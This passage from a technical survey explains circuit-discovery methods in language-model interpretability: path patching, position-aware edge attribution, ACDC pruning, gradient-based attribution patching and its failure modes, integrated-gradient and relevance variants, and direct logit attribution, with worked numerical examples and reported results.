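The input x occurs four times, once for each path, and each further layer doubles the number of paths. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip attention, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths, even counting only those that stay at one token position.

Nobody can test all of these, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test a hypothesis about which paths matter. They give the paths in that hypothesis the original input, give all others a different text, and measure how much the loss changes. A score of 100% means the loss doesn't change, and 0% means it changes as much as when they corrupt every path under study.

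They applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated phrase, in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token there. If this were the whole mechanism, the induction head's value and query inputs would depend only on the token at their own position, not on the first-layer heads. The hypothesis for values scored 64% and the one for queries scored 49%. Combined with a similar hypothesis for keys, they scored 28%.

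The attention patterns suggested why. Several first-layer heads attend largely to their own position, so part of their output is another encoding of the same token, which the induction heads could be using. Adding only those paths raised the scores to 86% for values and 73% for queries. The score for keys rose by only about two percentage points, to 56%, and the combined hypothesis scored 49%, leaving more than half of the behaviour unexplained. Testing whole heads could not have separated the information a first-layer head takes from its own position from what it takes from elsewhere.

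### Scoring each position separately

Many automatic methods drop token positions altogether. They compute a score for each edge at every position, add up the results and rank the edges by the total. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* by Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) illustrates two ways in which this can go wrong:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancellation** | | | |
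| Edge A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Edge B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Edge C | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| **Blurring** | | | |
| Edge D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Edge E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Edge F | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Edge A has by far the largest effects in its group but ranks last because its effects have opposite signs. Edge D has the largest effect at any single position in its group but also ranks last, because the other edges have moderate effects at both positions. Adding absolute values instead would fix the ranking of A but not of D.

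Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI by estimated patching effects, combining token positions in different ways. They summed absolute scores over all positions for one ranking and let positive and negative scores cancel across positions for another. The two rankings differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Using the same method on different subsets of the prompts produced a difference of only 3.9%, so noise explains little of the gap. To test for blurring, they replaced the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position, which changed 17.5% of the top 1%. So about one in six of the highest-ranked edges depends on how the researcher combines positions. Since all of these scores are estimates, the comparison can't show which ranking is closest to the exact effects.

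Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections between positions, along which a head reads a key or value from an earlier token. With positions separated, the model has about 593,000 edges for an average IOI prompt, compared with 32,491 without positions, and Llama-3-8B has about 26 million. Patching all of these exactly would take far too long, so PEAP estimates the effects from gradients.

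Haklay and colleagues build a circuit from the scores by starting at the logits of the final position and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. They then delete anything not connected to the input. They first tested this on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 41. They used 500 examples to find the circuit and another 500 to test it. The position-aware circuits were as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

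Part of this gain comes directly from how edges are counted. A method that ignores position has to keep an edge at every token or at none, so on a 12-token prompt each edge it keeps counts about 12 times. The rest of the gain presumably comes from choosing better edges.

### Token spans for prompts of different lengths

The year prompts all have the same number of tokens, and each position has the same role in every prompt. Most datasets are less regular. Averaging scores at token 7 makes little sense if token 7 is a name in one prompt and a verb in the next.

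Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, an ordered list of spans that together cover every prompt. Their schema for IOI sentences in which the correct name comes first has nine spans, including one for each name, one for "to the store" and one for "gave a drink". A span can hold one or more tokens, so "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the event span in a prompt about years.

The schema defines a smaller graph with one position per span. The score of an edge e in this graph is

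g(e) = (1/n) Σₓ Σₑ′ gₓ(e′)

where n is the number of prompts, the outer sum runs over the prompts x, and the inner sum runs over all token-level edges e′ that fall within the spans of e. The researcher selects a circuit in the small graph and translates it back into the tokens of each prompt for testing. Because the inner sum keeps the signs, effects at two tokens of the same span can still cancel. Important tokens therefore need spans of their own.

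Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. It received three groups of five prompts, wrote a candidate schema for each group, and merged the three into one. If the merged schema fit fewer than 80% of the 15 prompts, the process started again. Claude then assigned the tokens of every prompt in the dataset to spans, and a program checked that each token had exactly one span and that the spans were in the right order. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B failed to produce enough valid assignments.

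A language model that sees only the text may group tokens that the studied model treats differently. On the year prompts, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. To prevent this, Haklay and colleagues computed an importance score for each token from the gradient at its embedding and marked the tokens that scored above average. They told Claude to give a token its own span if it was marked in many prompts. Claude then split the year in two, as the human schema did.

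Haklay and colleagues compared the schemas on IOI and the year task in GPT-2 small, and on IOI and a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. They measured how often the circuit's top answer matched the full model's. In all four cases, the position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. Schemas that Claude wrote with the importance marks did about as well as human ones. However, the process is not fully reliable. The share of valid assignments in single runs ranged from 48% to 100%. They ran the process three times per task and used the run with the most valid assignments.

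A schema also requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order. IOI sentences can put either name first, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat the two orders as separate datasets. Combining them would have required putting both names in one span, which mixes signals that the circuit has to keep separate.

A small circuit can be hard to interpret when components have opposing effects, as the gender-bias results show. In a typical prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to complete "The pronoun she refers to the". Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts on which Llama-3-8B wrongly answered "nurse" or the equivalent. Small circuits tended to favour the correct answer, and the bias returned only as the circuits grew. A researcher who stopped at a few thousand edges could have found components that work against the bias.

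### Pruning backwards from the output with ACDC

PEAP scores all edges before building a circuit. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, instead tests edges one at a time and updates the circuit after each test. It starts with H as the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges in turn and replaces the value that an edge carries with the value from the corrupted run. It removes the edge e permanently if

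D(M ‖ H without e) − D(M ‖ H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model M and the remaining circuit, averaged over prompts, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

The threshold τ limits the damage from each removal, but the total damage can reach τ times the number of edges removed. The threshold also determines the size of the circuit. For a four-layer model with 1,377 edges completing Python documentation, a threshold of 0.095 left 34 edges and a KL divergence of 1.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 left 258 edges and reduced the divergence to 0.33. There is no general rule for deciding which of these is the right circuit, so researchers run ACDC at several thresholds.

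ACDC tests each edge after removing others, so the order in which it tests them can change the result. By default it goes from later to earlier layers, and within a layer from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. On an induction task, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the order of the heads within each layer. Head numbers are arbitrary, so a result that changes with them depends on the search procedure as well as the model.

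ACDC needs up to one forward pass per edge for every prompt, about as many as patching each edge once in the full model. The tests must also run one after another, because each depends on the results of earlier ones. A component that has lost all its outgoing edges can't affect the output, so skipping its incoming edges shortens the search somewhat and doesn't change the result. On 50 IOI prompts, with a single input per head, one run on GPT-2 small took eight minutes on an A100 GPU. Larger experiments that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

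To save time, Conmy and colleagues usually ignored token positions, so in the documentation task ACDC could not separate two functions that the same head performs at different positions. But for a task about gendered pronouns, they separated five important tokens and pooled the rest. In prompts such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", ACDC then found that MLP layer 7 at the word "is" had more incoming connections than any other component, whereas a search without positions could have identified only the layer.

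ACDC can also miss components that work against the correct answer. With the logit difference as the metric, removing such a component improves the score, so ACDC always removes it. With the KL divergence, any change in the output counts, but the threshold still has to be low. At a threshold of 0.0575 on IOI, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but missed 10.7 and 11.10. At 0.004 it included both, along with several heads outside that circuit. The metric also affected how well ACDC's overall result on IOI agreed with the known circuit, which Conmy and colleagues measured by the area under a curve of true against false detections, where 1 is perfect. ACDC scored 0.87 with the KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference.

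Redundant components cause a different error. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer in which two heads output x and y, and the MLP computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

When both heads output 1, the result is 1. Setting x to zero leaves the result at 1, so ACDC removes that head's edge. Setting y to zero as well would change the result to 0, so ACDC keeps the other edge. ACDC therefore reports only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order in which it visits the edges. Ranking the heads by their separate effects in the full model would miss both.

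## Estimating every patch at once with gradients

ACDC and exact patching both take about one forward pass per target. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, takes two forward passes and one backward pass however many targets there are. It approximates the metric as a linear function of each activation between its clean and corrupted values, with the gradient as the slope.

### The straight-line estimate

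Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted one. Write L(a) for the metric as a function of this activation alone, with the later layers recomputed. The measured effect is L(a′) − L(a). A Taylor expansion around a gives

L(a′) = L(a) + (a′ − a)ᵀ∇L(a) + ½(a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a) + …

The gradient ∇L(a) has one number for each entry of the activation, the rate at which the metric changes as that entry increases. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those rates change. Attribution patching drops everything after the first-order term and estimates the effect as

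Î = (a′ − a)ᵀ∇L(a)

Suppose a head's output has two entries, (1.0, 2.0) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 3.0) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.8, −0.3). The estimate is −0.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × (−0.3) = −0.7, so patching this head should lower the logit difference by about 0.7.

The saving comes from backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. It applies the chain rule backwards from the output, so one backward pass from the logit difference gives the gradient ∇L for every head and neuron at every position. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted activations, and each target's estimate then takes one subtraction and one dot product. For the 2,340 targets in GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompt pairs, this replaces 2.3 million forward passes with 2,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice the compute of a forward pass,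 so the total is equivalent to about 4,000 forward passes.

To estimate the effect of restoring a component instead of breaking it, the researcher swaps the two prompts and takes the gradient from the corrupted run.

Attribution patching needs a metric with a nonzero gradient at the starting point. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the KL divergence doesn't have one. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. KL divergence worked best for ACDC on IOI, but it doesn't work for attribution patching, so researchers use the logit difference or a log-probability instead.

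The accuracy of the estimate also depends on where in a component the researcher takes the activation. Patching a neuron just before or just after its nonlinear function has the same effect, but Kramár and colleagues use the value after it because that leaves one less nonlinear step between the activation and the output. Nanda also expected the estimates to be worse for whole layers or the whole residual stream, because patching them makes a bigger change. Researchers who work from coarse to fine can avoid this problem, since there are few enough large units to patch exactly.

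Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging over prompts, so that estimates with opposite signs don't cancel. They compare the result with the absolute value of the average measured effect, which lets opposite effects cancel. A component that helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half therefore ranks too high.

### Edges and sparse features

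An edge carries the output of a sender u to one input of a receiver v. Patching the edge adds a′ᵤ − aᵤ to that input and leaves the other receivers' inputs from u alone, so the estimate is

Î(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ)ᵀ ∂L/∂hᵥ

where hᵥ is the input to v. Syed and colleagues rank all edges by the absolute value of this score and keep the top k, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). GPT-2 small has 157 senders, counting the embedding, and 445 inputs, counting three for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the output. At each position, 157 activation differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

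Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended the estimate to sparse features. A sparse autoencoder writes an activation as

a = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues treat each fᵢ and the error ε as components of the model. By the chain rule, the gradient for fᵢ is vᵢᵀ∇L(a), so the score of a feature is

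Îᵢ = (f′ᵢ − fᵢ) vᵢᵀ∇L(a)

A feature that is inactive on both prompts scores exactly zero. Since only a few features are active at any position, this removes most of the million or so candidates in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. The formula also works without a second prompt if f′ᵢ is set to zero, and it then estimates the effect of zero ablation.

### Flat regions and cancelling effects

The estimate goes wrong when the metric curves between a and a′, and attention is a common cause. If a patch changes only one key, the attention weight at that key's position is a sigmoid function of its score s, measured relative to the other positions:

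σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a head attends almost entirely to one name, with s = 6, and the patch changes s to −6. The attention weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. But the curve is nearly flat at s = 6, with a slope of σ(6)(1 − σ(6)) = 0.00247, so the gradient estimate of this change is −12 × 0.00247 = −0.030. If the name contributes 2 to the logit difference at full attention, the true effect of the patch is −1.99 and the estimate is −0.06. A key that determines the answer would rank among those that do almost nothing. Restoring the key in the corrupted run has the same problem, because the curve is just as flat at −6.

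The estimate can also be too large. If the score starts at 0 and falls to −6, the attention weight drops by 0.498, but the estimated drop is 1.5, which is impossible because attention weights lie between 0 and 1.

Kramár and colleagues found the first kind of error in the open model Pythia-12B. Their prompts named a city and asked for its country, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one. Many queries and keys with large measured effects ranked far too low by estimated effect. For many of these, patching changed an attention weight by a large amount, as one would expect if saturation caused the error.

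They also found errors where a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. In Pythia-12B, two of the neurons with the most serious underestimates had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. For a typical neuron with any direct effect, the ratio was 0.77. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem.

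### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

AtP\*, the method that Kramár and colleagues propose, adds a repair for each of these errors. The query-key fix deals with saturation by computing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them. For a query, the steps are:

1. run the corrupted prompt and store the query;
2. combine it with the keys from the clean run and compute the softmax, which gives the attention weights that the patch would produce;
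3. subtract the clean weights and multiply the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights.

In the sigmoid example, the change in attention weight is now −0.995 instead of −0.030. For a key, we have to repeat the calculation for every later position that could attend to it and add up the results. The compute for a naive version grows with the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues rearrange the calculation so that the fix for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

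The fix changes only the estimates for queries and keys themselves. A head in layer 3 may matter because its output changes a query in layer 9. The head's estimate still relies on the ordinary gradient through layer 9's softmax, which may be just as flat.

GradDrop deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, and so produces L estimates for a model with L layers. The final score is

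(1/(L − 1)) Σ |Î without layer ℓ|

where the sum runs over the layers. Take the component from the cancellation example, place it in layer 3 of a 12-layer model, and let its whole indirect effect run through layer 8. Dropping layer 3 removes the component's own output, so that estimate is 0. Dropping layer 8 removes the indirect effect and leaves 1.00. The other ten estimates are 0.01 each. The score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10, ten times the plain estimate. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence of these numbers, and a component whose two effects cancelled completely would still score 0.09. GradDrop therefore accepts some false alarms to avoid missing components. It adds L backward passes, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. That is a noticeable cost for a repair that helps less once researchers average over a dataset.

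### Averaging the gradient along a path

Another way to handle a curved metric is to use its average slope instead of its slope at one end. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives the measured effect exactly as

L(a′) − L(a) = (a′ − a)ᵀ ∫₀¹ ∇L(a + t(a′ − a)) dt

Integrated gradients replaces the integral with an average over a few points. With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate in the sigmoid example is −0.994, which is almost exactly right.

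This accuracy takes many more passes, because each component needs its own set of intermediate activations. Components that don't feed into one another, such as the features of one layer, can share runs, but a component and those downstream of it can't. The number of extra passes therefore grows with both the number of points and the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues still used this method, with ten points, because the plain estimate was too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, which have the most nonlinear steps after them. The plain estimate was accurate for other features and error terms.

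EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids separate runs by blending the clean and corrupted prompts' embeddings in varying proportions. It runs the model forwards and backwards on each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the same activation difference as EAP. Using m blends therefore takes m forward and m backward passes for all edges together. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), the method is meant to correct for cases where the metric is locally flat at the clean input and the gradient there is too small even for an important edge.

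The theorem no longer guarantees the right answer, because every component is partly corrupted at each intermediate point, whereas an exact patch changes one component and leaves the others clean. EAP-IG can therefore differ from the measured effect even with unlimited points. It can also waste points, because most of the straight line between two embeddings may lie in flat regions. EAP-GP, introduced in 2025, instead uses the gradients to choose each step so that the path bends away from these regions, then averages along that path as EAP-IG does.

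### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching, or RelP, still uses the activation difference but, as Li and Subramani describe it, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method divides the output's value among the inputs of each layer in turn while preserving the total. A common rule replaces the slope of a nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. At an input of 2, tanh has a slope of 0.07 but a ratio of 0.48, so a component behind a saturated function still gets a substantial score. RelP needs only one backward pass.

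Relevance rules often treat normalisation or attention weights as constants. This removes some of the nonlinearity, but it can also remove real effects. If the attention weights are constant, a component that matters only because it changes where a later head attends will score zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, by Edin, Christensen and colleagues, raises this objection to an earlier set of rules and proposes a different correction, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM).

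GIM starts from a property of softmax. Let sⱼ be the attention score at position j, wⱼ the resulting weight and gⱼ the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the score is then

∂L/∂sⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If the head attends mainly to positions with similar content, their g values are nearly equal, so the gradient is close to zero. Lowering one score moves attention to another position that provides the same information.

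Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0. The first two provide the answer (g = 1) and the third doesn't (g = 0). The weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the gradient for the first score is 0.495 × 0.009 = 0.0045. The true effect of changing that score alone is also small, so the straight-line estimate isn't failing here. Lowering the first score to 0 reduces the total attention on the answer by only 0.009, while lowering the first two to 0 reduces it by 0.324.

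GIM is meant to detect the joint effect. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by a constant T to make the weights more equal. With T = 4, the weights in the example become 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, and the product that determines the gradient rises to 0.066, about 15 times as large (ignoring an overall factor of 1/T).

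GIM makes two other changes to the backward pass. It treats the scale factor in layer normalisation as a constant, because otherwise shrinking one component rescales the others, which hides part of the effect. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two factors that depend on the same input. For example, with X = 3, Q = 4X and K = 5X, the product QK is 180. Setting X to zero removes all 180, but the gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the effects through Q and K each in full.

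### Agreement with measured effects

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact edge patches on the Python documentation task, using the same four-layer model as Conmy and colleagues. The fit was weak, with R² = 0.27, so a straight line fitted to the estimates explains about a quarter of the variance in the measured effects. The line's slope was low, at 0.531, mainly because of scatter. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, and the correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the estimates and the measured effects must have almost the same spread. Syed and colleagues instead interpret the slope to mean that the estimates are about twice as large as the true effects.

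The gradient estimates badly overstated the effects of some edges. For one of the most extreme cases, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the edge's activation from its clean value to its corrupted value. The logit difference rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start predicted a much larger increase than the full patch produced.

Zhang and Wang's *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports rank correlations (Kendall's τ) for attention heads that range from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 on a factual task in Gemma-2-2B. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The estimate therefore orders about 68% of pairs correctly at a τ of 0.35 and 86% at 0.72, compared with 50% for random guessing.

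They also calculated the error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects across all heads. The next table gives this error for three kinds of estimate. The integrated gradients in the table are the exact version, computed with ten points along each head's own path.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
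| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 6.6% | 25.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | – | 30.6% |
| GPT-2, year task | 44.1% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 63.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | – | 71.4% |

The errors are much larger on factual prompts than on IOI, possibly because Zhang and Wang corrupted the prompts differently. They swapped names for IOI, but for the factual and year tasks they replaced a token with a random one from the vocabulary, which probably changes activations more. Integrated gradients still has some error on factual prompts, which is odd because an average along the exact path should converge to the measured effect. Ten points may be too few, or the estimates and the exact patches may differ in some other detail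 of the setup.

Integrated gradients also becomes too slow in large models. Zhang and Wang estimated that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B and did not run it on that model.

Zhang and Wang attribute the errors to curvature that arises mostly in later layers. In three models, the curvature of the whole network's response to a neuron was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of that neuron's own nonlinear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). If they are right, correcting one nonlinear step near the component will leave most of the error, so they propose a second-order correction based on the whole network instead. This is consistent with the benefit that Kramár and colleagues found from the query-key fix, because the softmax is the next step after a query or key, whereas Zhang and Wang patched heads, neurons and MLP outputs.

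GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 model and task combinations where Zhang and Wang compared them. This is unsurprising because GIM is designed to capture joint effects, but a researcher who plans to patch heads one at a time should not use it to choose them.

Li and Subramani compared two estimators, EAP-IG and RelP, with each other. Across six tasks and five models, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP layers had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36. The circuits that the two methods selected for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so the choice of estimator changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. At most one of the two methods can be close to the true ranking, and the comparison doesn't show which.

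### A weak fit with a useful ranking

Despite the R² of 0.27, EAP was good at finding known circuits. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC on IOI, the documentation task and the year task, scoring both against circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. EAP had the larger area under the ROC curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence scored higher on the third.

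A few extreme values can change R² a lot without changing which targets rank in the top k. Suppose 10 edges out of 100 have an effect of 1 and the other 90 have none. The estimate is 0 for each of the 90, 0.5 for nine of the important edges, and 6 for the tenth. Because of the one overestimate, R² is only 0.27, the same as in Syed and colleagues' experiment, but the ten highest estimates still belong to the ten edges that matter.

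The scores on IOI were distributed similarly. Most edges outside the known circuit scored close to zero, and only six scored above 0.25 in absolute value. The factual task in Gemma-2-2B also combines a good ranking with a poor fit. It had the highest rank correlation Zhang and Wang found, but an error of 51.7% on the top five heads.

EAP's measured success also depends on the benchmark. Syed and colleagues tested whether EAP recovers circuits that people had found, and they acknowledge that those circuits are imperfect. ACDC tests each edge after removing others and drops one of two redundant components, so it can disagree with a hand-built circuit for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of each patch.

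A large underestimate, however, can keep an important target from being tested exactly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that, on IOI in GPT-2, the 20 heads with the highest estimates included 19 of the 20 with the largest measured effects. The missing one was head 4.11, which helps to detect that a name is repeated. It had the seventh-largest measured effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Testing the top 30 heads exactly would have found it.

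On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP and then ACDC on the remaining edges than by running EAP alone. EAP removes most edges in a few passes, and ACDC, which is slower, can then correct overestimates among the rest.

### Circuits built directly from the estimates

Researchers who skip the exact patches and build a circuit from the scores alone need the selected edges to work well together. Of these repairs, GIM has the best claimed result on the MIB benchmark. Edin and colleagues ran EAP with GIM's modified gradients on the benchmark's public test set and report state-of-the-art performance for finding circuits. They compared it with exact edge patching, EAP, EAP-IG and several methods that don't rely on gradient estimates alone. Random circuits had a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32 in this comparison. The result comes from GIM's own developers, and the 2025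 competition on the same benchmark had no overall winner.

GIM therefore has the strongest claim to the best results on MIB, but it also makes some of the largest errors when estimating the effects of individual heads. These results are compatible because a circuit test removes redundant components together, and GIM is designed to account for that. Zhang and colleagues also caution that low error in estimating the effects of individual components doesn't imply a faithful circuit.

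Estimates can also fail to give a usable circuit. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters close parentheses in code. For example, given a line of Python ending in "print(str(str(454", the model should produce three closing parentheses. In preliminary tests, EAP and similar estimates didn't produce circuits with reasonable faithfulness, so Rai and colleagues used exact patching instead.

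They don't explain the failure, but the task differs from IOI in a way that may matter. Rai and colleagues found that the models rely on many unreliable components, most of which raise the scores of both right and wrong answers. When the answer depends on many small contributions, no clear gap separates the targets that matter from those that don't, so even moderate errors can change which ones are selected.

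Their metric may also have contributed. For exact patching, they used a score that includes the drop in the correct token's probability divided by its probability after the patch. If a patch lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.09, this term is 0.81/0.09 = 9, but a linear approximation from the starting point gives only 0.9. If they used the same score with the gradient methods, those methods would have greatly underestimated the most important components, even with a perfect estimate of the change in probability.

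To keep the computation for exact patching manageable, they patched only attention heads and left every MLP layer in the circuit. In each of their three largest models, they tested 1,024 heads but none of the 131,072 neurons.

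## Scoring components by their alignment with the answer direction

Each logit is a sum with one term per component, so researchers can score components by calculating those terms, without using gradients. Each term measures how much a component pushes the output towards the correct answer and away from the wrong one. One forward pass gives the scores of all heads, MLP layers and neurons at the final position.

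### Direct logit attribution

The output matrix has one vector u for each word in the vocabulary, and a word's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. With u₊ for the correct answer and u₋ for the wrong one, the answer direction is u₊ − u₋. If component c writes the vector w to the stream at the final position, its direct logit attribution is

A(c) = wᵀ(u₊ − u₋)

Ferrando and colleagues call this score direct logit difference attribution, or direct logit attribution when it is computed for only one word. A positive value means that the component favours the correct answer.

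Suppose the stream has three entries, and the output vectors are (1, 0.5, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 0.5, 1) for "John". The answer direction is then (1, 0, −1). Three heads write to the final position:

| Head | Write | Projection | Change in logit difference when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, copies "Mary" | (1.8, 0.6, −0.4) | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| B, works against "Mary" | (−0.7, 0.3, 0.5) | −1.2 | +1.2 |
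| C, steers A | (0.1, 3.0, 0.1) | 0 | −2.2 |

Head C determines which name A attends to. Without C, A would split its attention between the names and write (0.9, 0.6, 0.9), which adds nothing to the logit difference. The projection exactly predicts the effects of ablating A and B. But it gives C a score of zero, even though C writes the largest vector and ablating it lowers the logit difference as much as ablating A does.

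The same formula works for smaller units. A neuron's score is its activation times the dot product of its output weights with the answer direction. That dot product doesn't depend on the prompt, so you can compute it once for each pair of answers. A head's score is also a sum of terms, one for each position it attends to.

For a pair of prompts, the score is the change in the component's output between the prompts, projected onto the answer direction. This is closely related to attribution patching. If we treat the final normalisation as multiplication by a constant, the gradient at the output of the last MLP layer is the answer direction times that constant, so the two methods rank components within that layer identically. For earlier components, the gradient also includes paths through later layers, which the projection leaves out.

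### Indirect effects and normalisation

A component at an earlier position has no direct path to the final prediction, so direct logit attribution can't rank it. In the IOI example, only 156 of the 728 remaining targets are at the final position. The other 572 score zero, including the heads that detect the repeated name.

Normalisation causes a different error. Many models divide the final stream z by its root mean square, σ(z), before multiplying it by the output matrix. Suppose z has a projection of 8 on the answer direction and σ is 2, which gives a logit difference of 4. A head that writes a large vector at right angles to the answer direction scores zero, but if removing it lowers σ to 1.6, the logit difference rises to 5.

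In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by fixing σ at its value in the original run when computing projections. They compared projection, which measures a layer's direct effect, with ablation, which measures its total effect, for every attention and MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts. The projection was larger on most prompts and in most layers, and the two measures correlated well only in the late layers. They had expected ablation to have the larger effect, because it removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt the layers that follow. They attribute the results to later layers changing their output in ways that counteract the ablation.

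*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports a similar comparison for individual components on multiple-choice questions. It ranks the components of a Chinchilla model by direct effect and patches the top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers). The total effects followed the direct effects only somewhat. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while head 18 in layer 24 had an unusually large total effect, which came mostly through later heads that output the letter of the correct answer. The top 45 would exclude any component with almost no direct effect, so the comparison can't show how many important components the ranking missed.

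### Using the answer tokens to find a direction

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) try to include indirect effects without using gradients. They propose that running an answer token through the model on its own activates the components that would produce that token as an answer. Formally, they hypothesize that a component belongs to the circuit that distinguishes two answers if and only if it responds differently to the two tokens.

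To get a direction, they run each answer alone and subtract the final-layer residual streams:

Δr = r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)

For a question about the capital of France, a⁺ might be "Paris" and a⁻ "Rome". They then run two matched prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record how each component's activation changes. Let Δo be the change in component c's activation before its output matrix W, which converts the activation into a write to the residual stream. The component's score is

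S(c) = Δoᵀ(WᵀΔr) / ‖Δr‖

Saurez and colleagues convert the direction into the component's own space because they believe that projecting its write in the residual stream would add noise. But the two calculations give the same number, since

Δoᵀ(WᵀΔr) = (WΔo)ᵀΔr

and WΔo is the change in the component's write. For example, suppose Δo is (1, 2), the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and Δr is (2, 0, 1). The write changes by (1, 2, 3), whose dot product with Δr is 5. Converting Δr first gives (3, 1), whose dot product with Δo is also 5. Dividing by the length of Δr rescales every score equally and doesn't change the ranking.

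The component score therefore differs from direct logit attribution on the same two prompts only in the direction it uses. Direct logit attribution uses the output matrix's direction for the logit difference. Δr is the difference between the model's states after it has read each of the two answers, when it is predicting what comes next. The architecture does not guarantee that the two directions agree.

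Some agreement is built into GPT-2 because it uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings. The stream at "Paris" starts with the embedding of "Paris", so Δr contains u₊ − u₋ as a term. How closely the final directions agree depends on what the 12 layers add.

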